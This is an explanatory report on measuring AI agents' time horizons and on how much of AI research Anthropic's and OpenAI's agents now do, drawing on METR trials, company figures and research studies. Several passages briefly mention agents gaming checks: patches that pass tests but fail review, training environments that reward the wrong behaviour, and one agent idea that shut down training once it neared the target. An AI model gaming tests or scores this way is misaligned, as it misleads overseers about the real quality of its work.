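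The institute chose its own tasks and saw a similar acceleration, which makes it less likely that the faster pace is an accident of METR's task selection. However, the two series aren't fully independent. Both cover models from the same companies, METR now runs its evaluations on software that the institute developed, and some of METR's tasks are also about cybersecurity. Cybersecurity tasks also usually have a clear test of success, such as whether the agent obtained a hidden file, so the agreement doesn't extend to work that needs judgment.

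METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, although the horizons differ widely between domains. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. An AI system with a 12-hour horizon in software may therefore have a much shorter one in other work.

Data from real research work suggest that the 50 percent horizon is lengthening much faster than the 80 percent horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks needing four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's pair of figures gives a 50 percent horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling roughly every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from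 about 13 minutes to 16.

The two results differ because success rates improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. This fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's horizon on real work at 80 percent success grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. But the calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80 percent values lie far below the shortest task length in the data. The 50 percent result is more reliable, and it suggests that real work has followed METR's trend with some delay. Staff may also have given agents a different mix of tasks in October than in March.

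### What happens when the trend is extended

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in horizon within a couple of years. A doubling time of *T* months multiplies the horizon by 2<sup>12/*T*</sup> in a year. The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 39 hours | 130 hours |
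| 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours | 570 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 120 hours | 1,220 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours | 3,500 hours |

After two years, the slowest of these trends reaches about three 40-hour weeks of human work and the fastest about 88 weeks.

Uncertainty about today's horizon matters less over such periods. Suppose Opus 4.6 had a horizon of five hours, the bottom of its interval, instead of 12. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach any given horizon about four and a half months later than the chart predicts. If the doubling time is longer than 3.6 months, the delay keeps growing.

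METR extends an exponential because it has fitted the data best so far, doing much better on models released between 2019 and March 2025 than a straight line, which adds the same number of minutes each year, or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling off. Before it levels off, though, a logistic curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential, so the early data can't rule out a ceiling. Tiny changes in the data would also greatly change the ceiling a logistic curve predicts.

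Some extrapolations estimate the time horizon from a capability index instead. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own index similarly to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates fill the gaps in METR's record, but they are not measurements of the horizon, and they assume that the old relationship between the index and the horizon still holds for stronger models.

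### Why growth sped up after 2023

The timing points to reasoning models, which developers train through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1, in December 2024. It had a horizon of about 40 minutes, up from about five minutes for GPT-4o, released that May. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that by October 2025 developers were training all major general-purpose models this way, and attributes large gains to the method in fields where answers are easy to verify. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 10 percent to 25 percent in 2025, largely without bigger training runs.

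Reinforcement learning didn't produce a sudden leap in time horizons, though one would expect it to lengthen them quickly because METR's tasks are also easy to verify. Ryan Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments that greatly expanding reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached two hours and 18 minutes on the original suite. Greenblatt judged progress that year to be perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate.

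The jump from GPT-4o to o1 probably overstates the gain from reasoning, because most of it lies between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Later growth doesn't have this problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, horizons on suite 1.1 rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, or one doubling every 113 days. Even if the March correction lowered the later model's horizon by 20 percent and left the earlier one's unchanged, the doubling time would be 130 days, still much faster than the trend since 2019.

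Better tools may account for some of the improvement. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that many recent advances probably come from code interpreters, verification and agent software instead of larger models. METR chooses agent software for each model, sometimes the developer's own product, so its chart measures the model and software together. Yet tools can't explain most of the increase, because METR gave older models tools too. When it ran five models on the same tasks with two software systems, no horizon changed by more than about 35 percent. That is small compared with a rise from four minutes to 12 hours, although the test didn't include every kind of agent software that companies sell.

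Noise explains individual jumps better than it explains the whole speed-up. Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which was two months older, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether this acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. But errors specific to a few of METR's tasks wouldn't also shorten the UK institute's doubling time. Epoch AI's capability index, which doesn't use human task times, has also risen faster since 2024.

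### Whether the pace has to slow

If reinforcement learning caused much of the acceleration, there is reason to expect the pace to slow later. While reinforcement learning takes up one percent of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise total spending by only nine percent. Once it takes up half the budget, the same increase multiplies total spending by five and a half. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total supply of computing power, and the doubling time could lengthen back towards seven months.

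The argument depends on more computing power being the main way to get more out of reinforcement learning. But developers could also find better training tasks or methods that learn more from each attempt. Bengio and his co-authors draw the opposite lesson from 2025. They reason that since models improved so much without larger training runs, there are probably more such techniques to find. Companies could also use AI to find them faster.

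Some people who accepted the argument expected the slowdown to begin in 2026. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months shows no return to the old pace by then, but it is an average over several years and would not show a slowdown that began in the past few months. Detecting one would require reliable horizon measurements for new models, which the old suite could no longer provide. Even a full return to seven-month doublings wouldn't undo the gains already made. After two years of doubling every 3.6 months, horizons are about nine times longer than they would be after two years of doubling every seven months.

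## How much of AI development do AI systems already do?

By late 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's agents were independently completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. People at both companies still chose what to work on and which results to believe. Almost all the evidence comes from the developers, and their figures aren't directly comparable, because some measure lines of code and others measure finished tasks or the hours agents spend running.

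### Who writes the code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared code base. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its programming agent. The 80 percent figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic's method misses some of the lines Claude wrote and the remainder includes code that ordinary software generated automatically. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

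The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

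If output rose eightfold and Claude writes 80 percent of it, the remaining 20 percent is 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. If Claude writes 90 percent, the remainder is 0.8 times the 2024 amount. The estimate is rough because it combines a company-wide share with a typical engineer's output, but it suggests that most of Claude's code adds to what people used to write rather than replacing it.

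Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes didn't save it four years of labour.

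AI can therefore write a large share of the code while producing a much smaller gain in productivity. One guess, in a blog post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value.

Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on how good Claude's code is. Many think it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude also checks every proposed change for bugs before anyone can merge it. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful, though limited, extra check.

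Google's best-known figures come from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In April 2025 he put the share well above 30 percent, counting code in which engineers had accepted suggestions from AI. Both figures cover all of Google's software, not just its work on AI models. They also predate most of the rise in AI-written code at Anthropic, so they don't show that Google is behind.

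### Anthropic's tests of research skill

Anthropic tests how good Claude is at research, which code counts can't show, by giving each new model the same exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

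A threefold speed-up removes two-thirds of the running time, and a 52-fold speed-up removes 98 percent, which is only possible if nearly all of the original running time was unnecessary. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and cautions against expecting such speed-ups in real training. The exercise is still a fair way to compare models, and on that evidence Claude improved greatly within a year at a task with a clear goal and an automatic check.

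A larger experiment let agents choose their own methods. Anthropic asked Claude-powered agents whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of a performance gap that they closed:

share recovered = (*P* − *P*<sub>weak</sub>) / (*P*<sub>strong</sub> − *P*<sub>weak</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>weak</sub> is the weak supervisor's performance alone, *P*<sub>strong</sub> is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, and *P* is the strong model's performance under weak supervision. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

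The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also spent perhaps ten times as many hours on it as the two researchers, and the method they found didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A search that optimizes a single score risks finding a method that works only in the test setting.

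Anthropic's test of research judgment is harder to interpret. The company reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea in 51 percent of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64 percent.

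These percentages flatter the models, since Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better. In a control set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose that this 20 percent applies to Mythos Preview, and that researchers are about to take a detour in a share *q* of all their decisions. The model would then win

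0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of all comparisons. This exceeds one half only if *q* is above 68 percent, so researchers would have to be going astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions before the model's advice was usually better than their own.

The control set shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever Claude writes. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is also informative, because the selection of moments was the same for both models. However, with only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

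### What it means that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research and development on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of work and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude assigned the automation levels.

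The index weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), so a job that occupies many people for weeks counts for much more than a quick chore. On this basis, 26 percent of the work was at level 4, "leads", in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3, "collaborates", or higher, so at least 64 percent was at level 3 itself, where people direct the AI closely.

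A human still supervises the work that Claude leads. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data-processing pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. According to Mint, a level 5 AI system would also identify the problem on its own and deploy the solution without human involvement. The 26 percent doesn't mean that Claude directs a quarter of Anthropic's research programme, and the index doesn't measure how much of the company's progress is due to AI.

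The underlying change since February may also have been less abrupt than the increase. The 26 percent includes all work above a cut-off, so a modest improvement in the model can move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at once.

A bigger weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution. Its ratings may be too generous or too strict, and the published totals don't show which. The choice of records could also matter, because the list may leave out work with few written traces, such as a conversation about which idea to pursue. People mostly do this kind of work themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor figures like these.

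Anthropic disclosed that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*.

### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that it had achieved this. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

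OpenAI's definition of an intern doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may need. In the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Human interns need help too, so the name isn't unreasonable, but a manager couldn't expect this system to finish a three-day task unattended.

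The company's measurements come from an AI classifier that examines work sessions and estimates how long each task would have taken a person. The success rates include only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. They probably overstate how well the agents do across all their work, because research with no clear result is likely to be left out.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's second report, published on 18 November, gave the rates at which agents completed tasks without human intervention. By October these had reached 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours, both at least double the March rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison, so the new rates don't continue the series in the September report.

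These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not of all the research at OpenAI. If staff delegated half of their work and agents completed 46 percent of it, agents would be doing 23 percent of the total on their own. OpenAI warns that changes in what staff delegate may have affected the trend. The success rate will rise without any better model if researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, but it will fall if they come to trust agents with harder tasks.

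Success also varied widely with the kind of work, as OpenAI's estimates for August to October show below. The rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and those for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

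| Kind of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

Agents did best at monitoring, explaining and reporting, and worst at building things that other systems depend on. The 79 percent for monitoring may include training runs that went smoothly, where an agent can complete the task by correctly reporting that nothing is wrong, so it doesn't necessarily mean that agents catch four out of five faults.

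OpenAI's low rates for writing code don't contradict Anthropic's 80 percent, because the two companies count different things. If an engineer corrects an agent five times and then merges its sixth attempt, Anthropic's measure counts every line as written by the agent. OpenAI's measure counts the same task as one the agent didn't complete alone.

Anthropic has a statistic closer to OpenAI's. The company says that on the most open-ended tasks in Claude Code, Claude succeeded without corrections in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is more than double OpenAI's rate for tasks of four to eight hours. The gap doesn't show that Claude is the better researcher, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person, and each company uses its own AI judge to decide what counts as success.

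### Running time and spending

Use of agents at OpenAI has grown much faster than their success rates. The company values each researcher's daily use at the list prices that outside customers pay:

| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI's real costs are probably lower, because it doesn't pay list prices for its own models. EconoTimes reports that the increase can reflect a switch to more expensive models and changes in how the models and their agent software behave, as well as heavier use. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

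Running time has risen as well. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organization. Kahn calls this more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they produced, so the total includes any time they spent repeating mistakes.

By October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That is about 46 hours, the equivalent of roughly two agents working around the clock. At their daily peak, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least 16.

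Researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI recorded the most experiments per active experimenter since it began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power also grew considerably over that period, so the increase isn't due to agents alone.

### Which stages people still control

Agents have probably taken over more work in infrastructure and troubleshooting than in any other area. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't running properly. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the traffic. This evidence is more convincing than a count of the code agents write, because researchers who still needed human help would have kept asking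 for it. But agents rarely succeed without help at writing the code that serves finished models, so people remain heavily involved in infrastructure too.

In pretraining, agents now do much of the monitoring of training runs, but people usually have to help start them. People also had most of the ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are recollections from interviews, and it can be hard to remember who thought of what in a long conversation.

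Post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes most reinforcement learning, has changed less in this respect. OpenAI's researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. Reinforcement learning also needs a steady supply of environments with reliable graders, but agents built only 29 percent of training and evaluation environments unaided. An agent can usually tell when ordinary code fails its tests, but it has more trouble noticing that an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, because the code may run perfectly.

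In experimental research, people mostly set the goal and agents run the experiments. One Anthropic employee said that humans have the ideas and models test them about ten times faster than before. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers said that trying out an experimental tool now takes a day instead of several. They also complained of "AI slop" and of work that looks complete but contains mistakes that take a lot of effort to fix.

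Judging results is therefore still a large part of the human job, and it grows with the number of experiments agents run. People also decide what to work on and whether to scale up, pause or release a model. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text. That figure may understate the agents' influence, since a one-sentence suggestion can change a project's direction, while the code to test it runs to thousands of lines. The researchers still think they are better than the agents at picking ideas, but one of them had "no confidence" that this advantage would last.

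## Do longer time horizons and more code mean more research gets done?

Longer time horizons and more code probably mean that more research gets done, but much less than one would expect from the raw figures. Agents write code that passes its tests but that a project's own programmers would reject, and they can run hundreds of experiments without answering the research question. Randomized trials, the most direct way to measure the effect on people's work, have also become hard to run because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

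### Timing programmers with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in.

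Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer with AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

The slowdown is now out of date, since the best of those models had a time horizon of about an hour. The misjudgement still matters, because much of the evidence on uplift comes from people's impressions of their own speed. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, includes a self-reported productivity gain of around four times. METR (2026) notes that in the card Anthropic itself urges great caution about this figure.

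METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Trial and participants | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
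| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning programmers had gone from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up, although neither of the later results rules out that AI made no difference. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up. Some people declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people who might otherwise have accepted the restriction.

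Other problems arose during the trial. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

A blogger's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6 percent across the whole sample, 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the programmer who gained most. If the missing tasks had similar speed-ups, the true average would still be modest. But people had most reason to hold back the tasks AI would have helped with most, so the trial can't rule out a much larger effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models, unlike those of early 2025, do speed programmers up materially,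 but METR describes the data in its fuller account as only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

METR is considering other study designs, such as shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, or randomly assigning each person to work either always or never with AI. It has also tried to estimate productivity from code counts. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses standard economic assumptions about production to argue that Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents alone make its researchers more than twice as productive.

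### Code that passes its tests

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported how often maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, would accept AI-written code. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and addressed bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for faulty tests.

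METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch. It also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50 percent.

Even with this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower in maintainers' reviews than on the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug. The acceptance rate hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

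Agents had one attempt at each patch, whereas a human programmer would usually revise it after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit. There is only weak evidence that the gap between the models' test scores and their acceptance rates is growing. Test scores rose about ten points a year faster, but the difference is only four points, with a very large margin of error, among models that were the best at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the human patches averaged only about 17 changed lines.

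These results show why tests alone can't replace review. A person or another AI system has to separate the good patches from the rest, and a count of merged lines doesn't include that work. The results don't imply that half of the AI-written code at Anthropic is unusable, because the company's 80 percent figure covers only merged code.

### The budget at which people become better value

A patch can be good enough to merge and still contribute little to research. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure based on improvement and cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a given problem. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, but the human overtakes it on larger ones. This happens because agents have tended to find the easy gains quickly and then stall, while people keep making progress.

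Suppose an agent that spends *x* dollars achieves an improvement of *A*(*x*) percent, and people need *k* dollars for each percent. The expenditure horizon is then the amount *x* at which

*A*(*x*) = *x* / *k*

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. From May 2024 to April 2026, volunteers cut the training time on eight H100 chips from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate *k*, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending around 140 hours on these, which produced a combined speed-up of 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per percent. An AI judge's estimates for the wider set of records, adjusted to match the contributors' recollections, gave about 16 hours per percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per percent, which METR rounded to $2,500. Much of the time had gone into ideas that didn't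 work.

Six models then started from the record of March 2026, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments. METR reran the solutions many times because training times vary by chance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had achieved no real speed-up, so their expenditure horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 had achieved a speed-up of about 1 percent, which gave it a horizon of $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had achieved about 1.5 percent, and its horizon of $3,300 was the highest of the six. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speed-up of 4 percent.

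The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work, which METR considers very uncertain:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR also counted computing costs for the agents but not for the humans, because the two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the agents' spending. METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, but cheaper experiments wouldn't have lengthened the horizons much because the agents had mostly run out of improvements to find.

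The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70 percent of the two best models' ideas were good enough to merge, but these accounted for only 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, and most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs". One rejected idea shut down part of the training once the model had almost reached the target.

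The models started from a record to which other agents had already contributed, so fewer easy gains remained. METR also measured only agents working alone, and a person directing an agent might do better than either alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the models were not the newest available, since METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

### Newer models against experts

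By October 2026, newer models had done much better on similar problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 experts on eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing data for pretraining. The model or expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate agent, always Opus 4.8, wrote the code. This separated skill at choosing experiments from programming skill. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip.

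The main measure is a compute multiplier, which is the computing the best expert on a problem needs to reach a given score divided by the computing the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half as much computing as the best expert. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. If an agent beats people at every budget, their performance curves never cross and METR's expenditure horizon no longer exists. Opus 5.5 may have beaten people at every budget on some of these problems.

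The models' speed at reaching good results improved much faster than their final results did. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that the strongest experts repeated experiments to check whether a gain was due to chance, which Fable 5.1 rarely did.

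All eight problems could be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to establish the size of this drop, and the experts the model had to match had known the scoring method. A literature search could trace every idea in the model submissions to existing work, but the same was true of the experts' submissions. The problems evidently rewarded combining known methods skillfully, so they can't show whether a model would invent something when research requires it.

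### Agents with an open research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other called for a way to detect when the data given to a model for tables have changed in character. Agents had to write a paper on each question without seeing the original, and researchers from the original teams graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

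Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, further credit for experiments, and full web access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the agent software but did none of the research engineering. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

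The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors', but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial data sets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted spotted many of the flaws that the experts later named. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They reported their negative results honestly, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of hidden or misrepresented data in the final papers.

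A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software had much the same outcome, although this agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days. It also found real data for its experiments, which the first agent had largely failed to do.

Two questions can't represent all of AI research, and the graders weren't neutral. They had co-authored the study, had answered the same questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's organizers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Such biases could explain a borderline rejection better than a score of 1 out of 6 with detailed reasons. How much the result matters to an AI company is harder to judge, because outsiders don't know how much of the company's progress depends on answering open questions and how much on improving a known score.

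People can make up for some of these weaknesses by staying involved. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, a case study from August 2026, describes about ten weeks of work on neural network design. The agent carried out the research, while a person monitored it for one to two hours a day during active phases and occasionally intervened. The study does not claim that this was cheaper than employing a researcher.

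Supervision gets harder when many agents run at once. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project using Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in which agents wrote more notes within a day than the researchers could read in a week.

### Minutes at work, hours on the chart

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that the best-known charts greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He estimates from the companies' own data that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons derived from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, but his evidence for this comes only from OpenAI, because Google published figures for only one period. He leaves out Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data.

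The six and nine hours are estimates based on a capability index. The longest 80 percent horizon from METR that Naam cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure would reduce the gaps to 27 and 15 times. But Mythos Preview dates from early 2026, and newer models probably have longer horizons, so these smaller ratios may be too low.

A larger part of the gap could come from whose working time is measured. METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take people new to the work, and in its small test on its own code, maintainers were five to 18 times faster than newcomers. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer four hours would take someone familiar with the code between 13 and 48 minutes, a range that includes Naam's figure for OpenAI. This comparison assumes that OpenAI's time estimates refer to people who know the work well. Naam accepts that experts may be up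 to ten times faster, but replies that his gaps are larger than that. Dividing them by ten leaves factors of about three and four.

Success also means different things in the two sets of data. METR's agents pass if software gives their work a high enough score, while OpenAI counts tasks that agents finish without human intervention. Lee notes that in a real workplace, goals may change during the work, so a person may have to step in even if the agent has made no mistake. Some tasks are also impossible or too vague to complete. Naam's 16-minute figure already allows for such tasks and for faulty tools.

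OpenAI's October success rates on tasks of two to eight hours give a rough idea of how much it matters to allow for failures unrelated to task length. If a tenth of the tasks fail for such reasons, a curve of METR's type fitted to the remaining tasks has an 80 percent horizon about 60 percent longer. If a fifth do, the horizon is 2.7 times as long. Neither increase is enough to close a fifteenfold gap unless the difference in human working times is also taken into account.

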